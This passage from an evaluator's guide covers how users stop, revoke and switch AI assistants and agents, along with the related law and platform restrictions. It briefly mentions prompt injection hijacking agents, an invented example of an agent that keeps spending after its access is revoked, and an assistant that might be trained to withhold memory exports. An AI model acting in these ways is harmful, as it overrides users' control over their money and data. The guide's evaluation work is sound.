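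Designers can also plan stopping points in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether a later action can make up for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Pausing before such actions gives the user a chance to stop the agent before it causes effects that cannot be corrected.

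Requiring approval also means more interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their own approval rules, which also cover some actions that can be partly reversed, to 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks. The rules would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. No users took part, so the test doesn't show whether people would find that rate bearable. Michael and Roesner cite research showing that people who face too many prompts tend to grant too much.

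### What user studies add

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which people gave agents more access than necessary, though they became less willing to grant it after an agent made mistakes. The paper also describes a model trained to predict people's choices. It was right 66.9% of the time for people with no permission history, and 94.4% of the time on predictions it made with high confidence. Such a model could reduce the number of permission prompts, but about one in 18 of its high-confidence predictions would be wrong, so users would still need to be able to review and revoke any access it granted.

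In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants went through a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. One group approved or denied every action, another let the assistant decide when to ask, and a third set standing rules first. An evaluator could adapt this design to test exit by adding a point at which participants must stop the assistant and withdraw its access.

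In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people new to agents thought aloud in one-hour sessions while attempting two tasks with the commercial agents Operator and Manus. The same method would show whether people notice a stop button and what they believe it does. Most participants often used chatbots, so an evaluator should also recruit people who don't.

### Running the stop test

The test needs a payment card with a low limit, tasks whose correct results the evaluator knows, and accounts that contain no real customer data.

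1. Run the task once without interruption and count the agent's actions. Then repeat it, stopping after about 10%, 50% and 90% of that number. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) used this approach to interrupt web agents at set proportions of a task. Add one stop in the middle of a step that would be harmful to leave unfinished.
2. Try every way of stopping that a user might use: a chat message, the stop button, closing the app, and a second device. Repeat each combination at least ten times, because agents don't always act in the same order.
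3. Measure the delay from the stop command to the agent's last action, and count the actions it completed in between. Take both from the connected services' own records where possible, since the agent's summary may be wrong.
4. Ask testers to work out from the app what the agent did, and compare their answers with the records.
5. Try to reverse every completed change. The share reversible is the number of changes fully restored divided by the number completed. Report compensated actions, such as refunds, separately.
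6. Revoke all access, then test each permission immediately, an hour later and a day later. Ask the agent about a message that arrived after the revocation, so that it can't answer from a copy. Trigger any scheduled tasks, and set up a separate standing order for each check, since a purchase may use one up.

An outside evaluator can't tell for certain whether a token has been cancelled or the app has just stopped using it. The provider can check by keeping a copy of a test account's token and sending a request with it after access is revoked. It should publish the result.

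### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The gardener's agent has to correct invoices for 20 customers and email each customer about the change. It handles one customer at a time, so the task has 40 actions. The evaluator can restore the invoices but can't recall the emails. One run at each stopping point gives these results:

| Actions before stop | Delay | Actions after stop | Total completed | Reversible |
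|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 seconds | 1 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 20 | 15 seconds | 3 | 23 | 12 (52%) |
| 36 | 8 seconds | 2 | 38 | 19 (50%) |

The agent completed six actions after the stop commands. Four were invoice corrections, which the evaluator could reverse. The other two were emails, which matter more than the differences in delay. In the first two runs, the agent also halted after correcting an invoice but before telling the customer. The app should have reported this and offered to restore that invoice or send the missing email.

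The evaluator then disconnects the mailbox, calendar and invoicing program and cancels the subscription. The agent also has standing orders to buy compost from a test shop if the price falls below £5. An hour later, it can no longer use the mailbox or calendar, but the invoicing program still accepts its requests, and it buys compost when the shop lowers the price. Two of its four permissions are still valid. A day later, the invoicing program rejects its requests, but the agent makes a second purchase under its standing orders, so one permission remains.

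The provider could reasonably keep the invoicing delay if it told users how long access lasts. The compost order fails the third condition for a live exit, effectiveness, because the agent is still spending the gardener's money after she has left. Cancelling open orders along with the subscription would fix this.

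## Measuring the cost of switching to another AI provider

Someone who replaces one AI provider with another has to set up the new service as well as shut down the old one. The fourth condition for a live exit is that she can manage this, which depends largely on how much work it takes and how much she can bring with her. Paul Klemperer's *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs* (1995) and Joseph Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) survey the economics of switching and contain most of the theory an evaluator needs.

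### When switching pays

A user gains by switching only if

*v* × *T* > *s*

where *v* is how much more the rival is worth to her each month, after any difference in price, *T* is the number of months she expects to use it, and *s* is the switching cost.

Suppose a freelance translator finds an assistant that is worth $5 a month more to her than her present one, and she expects to use it for 24 months. She would gain $120 from switching, but the move would take six hours, which she values at $25 an hour, for a total cost of $150. She is better off staying, even though the rival is the better product. Switching would be worthwhile if the move took less than 4.8 hours, if the rival were worth more than $6.25 a month extra, or if she expected to keep it for more than 30 months. This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of switching, because she bears the cost at once and receives the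 gains over time. If she discounts future gains by 1% a month, the $120 falls to about $106.

Because of the $30 difference, her present provider could raise its price by $1.25 a month for those two years before she would gain by leaving. If the rival were no better than what she has, the increase could be $6.25 a month.

The formula also makes Kukathas's point about wages more precise. A provider can keep the translator by improving its service, which lowers *v* because the rival's advantage shrinks, or by making her chats hard to export, which raises *s*. Only the second makes it harder for her to leave.

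### Bargains first, higher prices later

Because customers are hard to win away once they have joined, firms offer bargains to new customers and charge locked-in ones more. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs".

Suppose two identical assistants each cost $240 a year per user to run, and switching between them costs a user $150. In the second year, a provider can charge its existing customers up to $390, because a customer who left would pay a rival $240 and spend another $150 on the move. Both providers expect to make this $150 profit on each new customer in the second year, so they compete by cutting the first year's price to $90. The customer pays $480 over two years, the same as if switching were free.

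Competition for new customers can fully offset the higher prices that captive customers pay later, but only if providers hand over all of their later profit at the start, and they often can't or needn't. A provider whose plan is already free could go lower only by paying people to sign up, which would attract many who only wanted the payment. Some providers also charge everyone the same price, so they have to choose between a low price that wins newcomers and a high one that earns more from captive customers, who count for more as the market matures. Klemperer concluded in 1995 that switching costs generally raise prices. Farrell and Klemperer accepted that competition for new customers can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer, but thought that it is more often weaker.

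Even if early discounts fully offset later high prices on average, the result can be unfair to individuals. Someone who joined after the discounts ended, or who stays for ten years, pays for other people's discounts. A cheap first year also doesn't help a user who is stuck in her third year with an assistant that no longer suits her work. An evaluator can look for this pattern by comparing the prices, usage limits and advertising that new customers get with those that two-year customers get.

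### What the user leaves behind

To estimate *s*, the evaluator needs to list what a user would have to replace. The figures below are invented and add up to the translator's six hours.

| Left behind | What replacing it involves | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Exporting old conversations and finding a way to search them | 0.5 |
| Memory | Teaching the new assistant about clients and projects | 1 |
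| Instructions | Rewriting rules about tone and format, and checking that they work | 0.5 |
| Connected accounts | Granting access to the mailbox and files again, and revoking the old access | 1 |
| Automations | Rebuilding scheduled tasks and testing them | 1.5 |
| Habits | Learning new menus and which requests get good results | 1.5 |
| Attachment | Giving up a familiar manner or character | – |

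The evaluator can get real figures by asking users to switch providers and timing them. The results should include the slowest users as well as the typical ones, since a self-employed gardener whose AI agent is connected to three accounts may need days, while a hobbyist needs ten minutes. The evaluator should also count cash costs, such as the unused part of an annual plan. Users' attachment to a service can't be sensibly converted into hours, so it is better to describe it separately than to invent a figure for it.

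Multihoming, or using several competing providers at once, reduces the total cost of switching. A user who already does some of her work with a rival has learned its menus and connected her mailbox, and she can move the rest one task at a time.

### What the import tools move

In March 2026 two large providers, Anthropic first, began offering tools for users switching from another assistant. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user pastes a ready-made prompt into her old assistant to request a list of everything it has stored or learned about her, including instructions, personal details, projects and preferences. She then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts and stores what it identifies as the key information. The tool is available on all plans, on the web and in the desktop app.

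Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that the import takes under a minute and that a first conversation will feel "like your hundredth". The help page, however, calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in what the user pastes and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Jimenez (2026), a software engineer, complained in *Claude Import Memory Is Just a Prompt, Not a Migration* that people could have done the same thing by hand in 2023. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but a button in the settings reaches people who would never have thought to do it themselves.

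Google followed on 26 March with a similar prompt for importing memory and a way to upload whole conversations (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). The user downloads a ZIP file of her chats from the old provider and uploads it to Gemini, where she can search and continue them. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* limits uploads to five files a day, each up to 5 GB. At launch, the tools were available only to adults with personal accounts outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By October, Meta also accepted chat files from other services, according to Tech and Social Cohesion (2026, *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*). Google was still promoting both kinds of import on 19 November (Google, 2026, *ICYMI*).

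None of these instructions covers connected accounts or scheduled tasks, and habits can't be transferred in a file. For the translator, the tools help with the first three rows of the table, which account for two of the six hours her move would take. If an import does that work in half an hour, her move takes 4.5 hours and costs $112.50. That is just under the $120 she stands to gain, so switching is now worthwhile.

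Both memory tools depend on the assistant she is leaving. It has to answer the prompt fully and accurately, and its answer is only a model's description of what the provider has stored. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* says that ChatGPT's memory must be switched on first, and that anyone who has just switched it on should wait a few hours. A provider that wanted to make leaving harder could train its assistant to give a brief summary or refuse. An evaluator can check the assistant's list against the memories shown in its settings.

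Whether users can take their chats with them depends on the old provider's export function. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that users on the free, Plus and Pro plans and in eligible university workspaces can export from the settings. It also warns that they may have to prove they own the account, so someone who has lost access to the email address may be unable to export. Exports also differ in what they contain. *Liquifying Your AI Conversations*, by the developer of a conversion tool, reports that Google exports separate pairs of prompts and responses, not whole threads. If so, a user could move complete conversations into Gemini but not out of it, which is a good reason to test each pair of providers in both directions.

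Someone who opted out of AI training with her old provider could let a new one train on the same conversations if she imports them without first checking the settings. Google, for example, uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, according to its help page. The imported file may also contain other people's private information, such as the addresses of the gardener's customers.

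Selective Memory, a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, addresses part of this problem. It runs on the user's own computer, flags conversations in an exported ChatGPT or Claude file that look sensitive, and lets the user remove or edit them before uploading the rest. Tech and Social Cohesion notes that it currently requires installing the programming language Python, so it is more a demonstration for providers than a solution for most users.

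### Testing what survives the move

An import can finish without an error message and still leave the new assistant with much less information than the old one had. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, studied this loss with 48 invented histories and two small open-weight models, Llama and Qwen. One model condensed a history into notes, and the other answered questions from them. The second model's accuracy was 9.9 percentage points higher than with its own notes in one direction of the swap, and 13.3 points lower in the other. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's 65%, so a model can apparently gain from a switch when the other model's notes are better than its own.

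Facts stored in a fixed format, such as a project followed by its deadline, moved with almost no change in accuracy. Notes were also hard to repair. Goyal and Ray tried to restore the new model to 90% of its normal performance in 48 cases. They never succeeded with the notes alone, but with the original history they succeeded in 34 of the 48 when switching in one direction. The import prompts produce notes of this kind, so a user should download her full chat history before closing the old account, even if the new assistant accepts only a summary.

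Imported memories can also go out of date. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four open-weight models on facts that an assistant works out from a user's own definition, such as "important contacts" meaning people she has met a certain number of times recently. When the definition or the underlying records changed, the models worked out at most a quarter of the changed items correctly. A pasted list of important contacts may therefore be out of date a month after the move, with no calendar to update it from.

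An outside evaluator can test fidelity by running the same tasks before and after a move:

1. Open a test account with the old assistant and teach it about an invented person over a few weeks. Include instructions, projects, personal details and some corrections, and delete a few facts again.
2. Write about 40 tasks that depend on this knowledge and have a known right answer, such as drafting a reminder to the client who always pays late.
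3. Run them on the old assistant, each in a fresh chat.
4. Run them on the new assistant in three conditions: with an empty memory, after the import, and with an empty memory but all the relevant facts written into each request.
5. Look for new errors, such as invented memories or deleted facts that have come back.
6. Change a few facts, wait a month and repeat the tasks they affect.

The measure of fidelity is

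(score after import − score with empty memory) ÷ (score with all facts − score with empty memory)

Fidelity is adapted from Goyal and Ray's measure, which compares a new model using inherited memory with the same model using its own. Suppose the new assistant gets 6 tasks right with an empty memory, 24 after the import and 36 with all the facts. The import adds 18 correct tasks out of a possible 30, so fidelity is 60%. If the old assistant got 34 right, comparing that score with 24 would mix up lost memory with differences in the two assistants' abilities.

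These results are invented, but they show how a fidelity score affects the cost of switching. After the import, the new assistant could do 12 fewer tasks than it was capable of. If the translator needs five minutes to correct each gap, she spends another hour, which brings the cost of her move to $137.50, and switching no longer pays.

### How many people already use a second assistant

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026 who had used an AI assistant in the past month, and weighted the answers to resemble AI users in general. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. About four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task.

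Most users evidently know that rivals exist and have managed to open one. This is some evidence that they meet the knowledge and reach conditions, but it doesn't show that they could move their work. The 43% figure also needs careful interpretation, because Zou counted as multihoming anyone who named different main assistants for at least two kinds of task. An office worker who uses ChatGPT at home, and Copilot at work because her employer pays for it, would count without having chosen between them.

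The other 57% are harder to interpret. Someone who uses ChatGPT for everything may have found that it does everything well, or may be putting off the trouble of switching. Zou asked people to rate habit and switching costs as reasons for their choice, but writes that the survey can't show how much switching depends on fit and how much on habit. Experiments that pay people to switch, which a later section covers, are better suited to that question.

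Zou works for Profound, which sells businesses information about how AI assistants present their brands. The company therefore has a commercial interest in this market, but no obvious reason to favour one assistant over another.

The survey also found that more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, yet about 60% did not know whether their assistant trains on them. Zou then counted how many of five protective measures, such as deleting history or using temporary chats, users had adopted. Users who knew their assistant's training policy had adopted 0.34 more measures, other things being equal, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more.

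Zou concludes that information matters more than concern. That comparison depends on the units, since going from the lowest to the highest level of concern would add about 0.67. But most users were already near the top of that scale, so the difference between users that a provider could change is in what they know. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because people who open the privacy settings to delete their history may learn about training there.

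Zou's choice experiment gives some values for *v*. People choosing between imaginary plans acted as if a promise that no human would read their chats was worth $11.20 a month, and a promise not to train on those chats $2.97. Over 24 months, the first promise is worth about $269, which would justify the translator's six-hour move, while the second is worth about $71, which would not. People who say they would pay for privacy may not do so, and only 18% of those surveyed had ever paid for it.

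### When the old model disappears

Providers sometimes force unwilling users to move. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests spread on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The rest of ChatGPT stayed available, so these users lost a model without changing provider.

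Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes. One user had made it a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". About 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Few described moving to another service, which Lai attributes partly to how people understood what they had lost. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", one wrote of a companion. A user who believes this would not expect to get Rui back by exporting his name and history to a new service.

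Lai uses Hirschman's terms to interpret the protest: with exit apparently closed, users turned to voice. It worked in August but not in February.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or how to switch. GPT-4o mini classified the posts, and Wu's checks on the classification are still preliminary, covering only the reasons in a sample of 200 posts. In those checks, one human coder agreed well with the majority of five models on which posts cited the lack of an equivalent.

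Both studies drew on people who used a protest hashtag. Users who switched to GPT-5 or to a rival without regret had little reason to post, so neither study can show how many people lacked a substitute. On Olsaretti's objective standard, users who believe they have no substitute may still have one. To test whether the creative business has one, an evaluator could run the business's usual tasks on GPT-5 and several rivals and have someone judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

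Companionship is harder to test this way. Colburn's party guest who accepts only champagne is merely fussy, but one user in Lai's sample wrote that GPT-4o had saved them from anxiety and depression. Losing that could be serious harm even by Colburn's strict standard. Lai also cites a study of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app, in which some users tried to recreate their companion on another service. An export of chats and instructions may help such users a great deal. Providers can help the others by giving long notice and keeping old models available for a time.

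### Whether memory traps users and agents free them

Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that an AI system's memory gives the company behind it power over the user. In their account, the system keeps a detailed record of its interactions with the user, while she forgets most of them. She comes to depend on the company for her own history, which makes it harder for her to leave. The paper is theoretical and leaves this proposition for others to test.

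Goyal and Ray found that notes written by one model can lose value when another model uses them. Notes passed in the opposite direction gained value, which suggests the loss is not inevitable. In Wu's study, 11% of the posts that gave a reason mentioned personalised support or a shared history of working together, compared with 37% for trust and the relationship and 31% for the model's style and the quality of its answers. Among these users, at least, stored context seems to have mattered less than the model's character, which import tools cannot transfer.

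AI agents may take over some of the work of switching, but finding a better provider is only the start of that work. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents may search more easily than people or know more about what is on offer, which would intensify competition. The translator spent none of the six hours searching, so better search would not have reduced that time.

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to the work of switching providers. Fifteen people downloaded their data from services such as Amazon and Google, and an agent on their own computers tried to predict what they would later buy on Amazon from a list that included 40 decoys. Its top five choices included a real purchase in 86.6% of cases with Amazon data alone, and in 90% with Google data added. The improvement is small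 and nobody in the study changed provider, but the agent used bulky exports that most people could not interpret. Such an agent could plausibly turn an old chat archive into instructions for a new assistant.

The agent would need access to both accounts, however, which creates the revocation problems described in the previous section. If one of the competing providers built it, its advice on whether to move would be suspect. The agent would also learn about the user as it worked, so she might find it hard to leave too. Some platforms also exclude rival agents.

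The two views are compatible, since memory could make switching harder while agents make it easier. To measure both effects, researchers could give volunteers the same assistant for three months, with memory on for a random half, and then offer everyone the same better assistant from a rival provider. Within each half, some would get an agent to help them move. Comparing how many people switched in each half would show the effect of memory, and comparing those with and without an agent within each half would show the effect of the agent.

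### What EU law lets users take with them

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right to get a copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. They can also have the data sent directly to another company where technically feasible. The right applies when the company uses automated processing and relies on the person's consent or a contract with them. It therefore covers AI assistants, and a user's own messages are the clearest example of data they have provided.

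The right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR may not cover everything in an assistant's memory. Under European regulators' guidance, portable data includes what a company observes as people use its service, but not what it infers about them. A saved note such as "Prefers short emails" may be the user's own instruction, which is portable, or the assistant's conclusion, which may not be. The user can still ask to see such conclusions under the separate right of access. Exercising the portability right also must not harm the rights of others, which matters if the user's chats contain many customers' details.

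Direct transfer is rare. *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), describes it as still a work in progress with few exceptions, and doubts that technical difficulty can be the reason. DTI promotes transfers between services and counts technology companies among its partners. It has published a shared format for conversation histories, described in its *AI & Data Portability*, which would save each provider from decoding its rivals' files. But Article 20 does not require a user's new provider to accept her data. Europeans could therefore have a right to export their chats from ChatGPT but no access to Google's import tool.

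The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has stronger rules on switching, but it is less clear that they cover assistants. They apply to "data processing services", a term that legislators defined with cloud computing in mind and that includes software delivered online. Customers can switch with no more than two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days and, from 12 January 2027, may not charge for it. The data that customers can export includes data their use of the service helped to generate, except trade secrets and other protected material, so it might include some of an assistant's memory.

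A paid assistant for businesses plausibly fits the definition. It is less clear whether a free consumer chatbot does, and until a court or regulator decides, an evaluator should not assume that these rules protect its users. A different part of the Data Act, on data from connected devices, includes virtual assistants only when they interact with such a device, so it could apply to an assistant that controls someone's heating but not to one that helps with her letters.

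The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to provide continuous, real-time portability. It lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but the duties apply only once the European Commission has designated a company's service. DTI reported in March 2026 that the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and others had asked the Commission to designate assistants and chatbots.

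An evaluator in the EU can test the existing right to data portability by asking a provider to send a test account's conversations directly to a named competitor. The provider has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. The evaluator should record whether the provider makes the transfer, offers a download instead or explains why a transfer isn't feasible, and then try to open whatever arrives.

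## Limits on switching set by platforms and other users

A translator who moves every chat and instruction to a new assistant may still be unable to do everything she did with the old one, because other companies control the devices and services where she uses it. Her phone's maker may reserve some functions for one assistant, her messaging app may exclude rivals, and a shop may block outside agents. Moving may also change little if the new assistant runs on the same underlying model, or if everyone she works with keeps using the old one. These obstacles mainly affect the fifth condition for a live exit, an acceptable alternative. Better export tools don't remove them.

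### What rival assistants can do on an Android phone

Android users can install a rival to Google's assistant, Gemini, but the phone limits what the rival can do, according to the European Commission's official Q&A, *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Gemini has almost exclusive access to functions such as starting the assistant by voice, understanding what the user is doing and acting in other apps. A rival can recommend a restaurant in its own window, but it can't open the delivery app and order the user's usual dish.

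The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. The European Commission designated Android under the act in 2023, so it could enforce this duty without designating any chatbot. On 16 July 2026, it set out what Google must do. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) estimates that 60% of EU users have an Android device.

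The decision covers 11 features in four groups: ways to start an assistant, access to context such as the screen and microphone, actions in apps and settings, and resources such as the AI models stored on the phone. Google must open all of them to rival assistants free of charge, including on other manufacturers' phones, and may not require a rival to be the user's default assistant. It has until 1 August 2027 for most of this work, and a year longer to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Until these deadlines, an evaluator should expect to find many of the old restrictions.

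Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, arguing that the order on Android and another on sharing search data would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. The security argument has some force, because an assistant that can operate other apps could be tricked into reading private messages or spending money. The Commission partly accepted this point. For five of the features, including control of other apps and central access to their data, Google may admit only assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Google and independent certifiers will assess each assistant's application within four weeks.

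Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, criticises this arrangement because competing assistants need those five features most. Google will define the detailed criteria, approve the certifiers and be able to suspend an assistant temporarily. Some criteria, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are hard to verify. In an earlier decision, the Commission had refused to let Apple choose which companies benefit.

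Software that can open a banking app should have to pass a security check, but Google will have a large say in whether its own competitors pass. Once the scheme starts, the number of rejected applicants and the reasons for rejecting them will be better evidence of whether Google treats competitors fairly than the wording of the criteria. It would also be useful to know whether Gemini, Google's own assistant, would pass.

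Even if every rival gets full access, manufacturers may still preinstall an assistant and make it the default. A later section covers choice screens, which ask users to pick a default.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

WhatsApp users could once message AI assistants that competed with Meta AI, the assistant made by WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Providers connected these assistants through the WhatsApp for Business API, an interface that companies use to link their own systems to the app. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced a policy banning general-purpose assistants from this interface, which left Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp.

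The Italian Competition Authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival assistants in Italy while it completed the investigation, which was due to end by 31 December 2026. The European Commission opened its own case the same month. In March 2026 Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee, but the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee amounted to another ban.

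On 9 June the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp on the old terms (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order doesn't settle whether Meta broke the law. It lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

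Meta objected that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. It also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The Commission rejected these arguments in its full decision, published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission acted early because it feared competitors might disappear before it could finish an ordinary investigation.

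As Meta points out, carrying other companies' messages costs money, so a fee could be fair. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said that competitors could not sustain the fee, but Chan notes that she gave no details. Whether a fee excludes rivals depends on how it compares with what they earn. If a platform charged 5 cents for each reply and a typical user received 200 replies a month, the assistant's provider would owe $10 a month for that user, which it could hardly afford if the user had a free account. If the platform charged half a cent, the provider would owe $1.

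Excluding a rival AI service from WhatsApp affects some users more than others. Most can open the rival's own app and copy text across, which is inconvenient but acceptable. Someone whose phone plan includes WhatsApp but little other data may have no practical way to use the rival. An evaluator should therefore test the rival both inside and outside WhatsApp, and report which users depend on WhatsApp to reach it.

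### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A shop can also prevent a user from changing agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. If the self-employed gardener asks it to order compost from Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page on her computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and her own browser handles all communication with Amazon. Her password stays on her device, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

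Amazon's lawyer set out the company's complaints about Perplexity's agent, Comet, in a letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). Comet had identified itself as Google's Chrome browser, and when Amazon blocked it in August 2025, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that evaded the block. Amazon wrote that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that tracking it had been expensive. It also cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to phishing and to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or message take control of an agent.

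Amazon publicly argued that shopping agents, like food delivery apps, should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, so it also has a commercial reason to keep out other companies' assistants. EFF's brief argues that an anti-hacking law should not give Amazon a veto over how people use public web pages. Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

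Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the user, not Perplexity, to be accessing Amazon's computers. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm to shoppers weak and its security concerns unconvincing. On 10 September it rejected Amazon's further attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is back in the district court, which has yet to decide it.

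The ruling gives users limited protection because it covers only the two anti-hacking laws and an agent that works through the user's own computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a court might treat an agent differently if its provider's servers contact the shop directly, and that shops can still use technical blocks and their terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves.

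For now, the gardener may be able to use Comet on Amazon, but she can't count on it. An evaluator should record whether the agent completes a purchase, whether it identifies itself and whether the shop's terms allow its use. If an agent works only while it poses as an ordinary browser, the user could lose that alternative with the next security update. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, but it would be easier to accept if shops used that information to block agents that are unsafe, not simply those that compete with their own.

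### When the assistant comes with something else

Bundling, or selling several products as a package, makes switching harder because a user who stops using one part may have to keep paying for it. In the previous section's example, the translator gained $5 a month from a better assistant. Suppose both assistants cost $20 a month, but the old one is part of an office package that she needs for other work. If the package costs the same whether or not she uses its assistant, she has to pay for both and loses $15 a month by switching, not counting the time it takes to move. The new assistant would have to be worth over $20 a month more to her than the old one, and few are likely to be.

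Bundles can also benefit users. A package may cost less than its parts, and an assistant that already works with users' documents saves them from having to connect one. The evaluator should check whether users can buy the package without the assistant, as Microsoft's Australian subscribers could with the Classic plan, and how much less they would pay. If the price is no lower without the assistant, the evaluator should add the rival's full price to the cost of switching.

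Employees also can't switch assistants on their own when their employer pays for one and blocks the rest. The employer may have good reasons, such as protecting clients' data or avoiding a second bill. The next section covers the separate problem of employers who require staff to use AI at all.

### Several products with one supplier

A long list of alternatives may include many products that depend on the same company. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide the models, data and computing behind AI products, and lists "reduced optionality", or a loss of choice, among the harms these networks can cause. A few well-resourced organisations dominate the development of the most advanced models, and smaller companies build products on them.

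Limits set by platforms affect business customers in particular. Some model providers bundle their models with tools for building and running applications. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a company that designs its software around one model's peculiarities may find it expensive to switch. For example, a dental practice's booking software might rely on a particular model to sort patients' messages. The software company can sign a contract with another model provider in a day, but it may then have to rewrite its instructions to the model and check again that the system recognises an emergency. To estimate the cost, it can run a few hundred old messages through a second model and time how long its staff take to fix the errors. The dentist, who may not know which model the software uses, has even less control over switching.

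Whether a shared supplier matters depends on why someone wants to leave. Suppose four of the six chatbots in a market use model A, one uses model B and one uses model C. A user who dislikes the price or menus of a chatbot that uses model A has five alternatives. If she objects to how model A answers medical questions, she probably has only two, although a company can change a model's behaviour somewhat with its own instructions. An outage at model A's provider would also leave her with two.

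The evaluator can look for suppliers in technical documentation, privacy policies and the lists of outside data processors that many providers publish for business customers. Asking the chatbot is less reliable, because models sometimes misidentify themselves. The inventory should list the model and the cloud company separately, since two products with different models may still depend on the same data centres. If a provider won't name its supplier, the evaluator should mark the supplier as unknown and not count the product as an independent alternative.

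### When everyone else stays

Someone may have a good alternative and still be worse off for leaving alone. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three co-authors measured this effect in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), a study of TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American university students. They asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students at their university, including themselves, deactivate their accounts. The choices could have real consequences, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

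| Average answer from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

The second row shows that, on average, users would have preferred a month in which nobody around them used the apps. A conventional study would have measured only the first row and concluded that users benefit from them. In a product market trap like this one, each person stays because the others do, though many would prefer the product not to exist. An estimated 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed.

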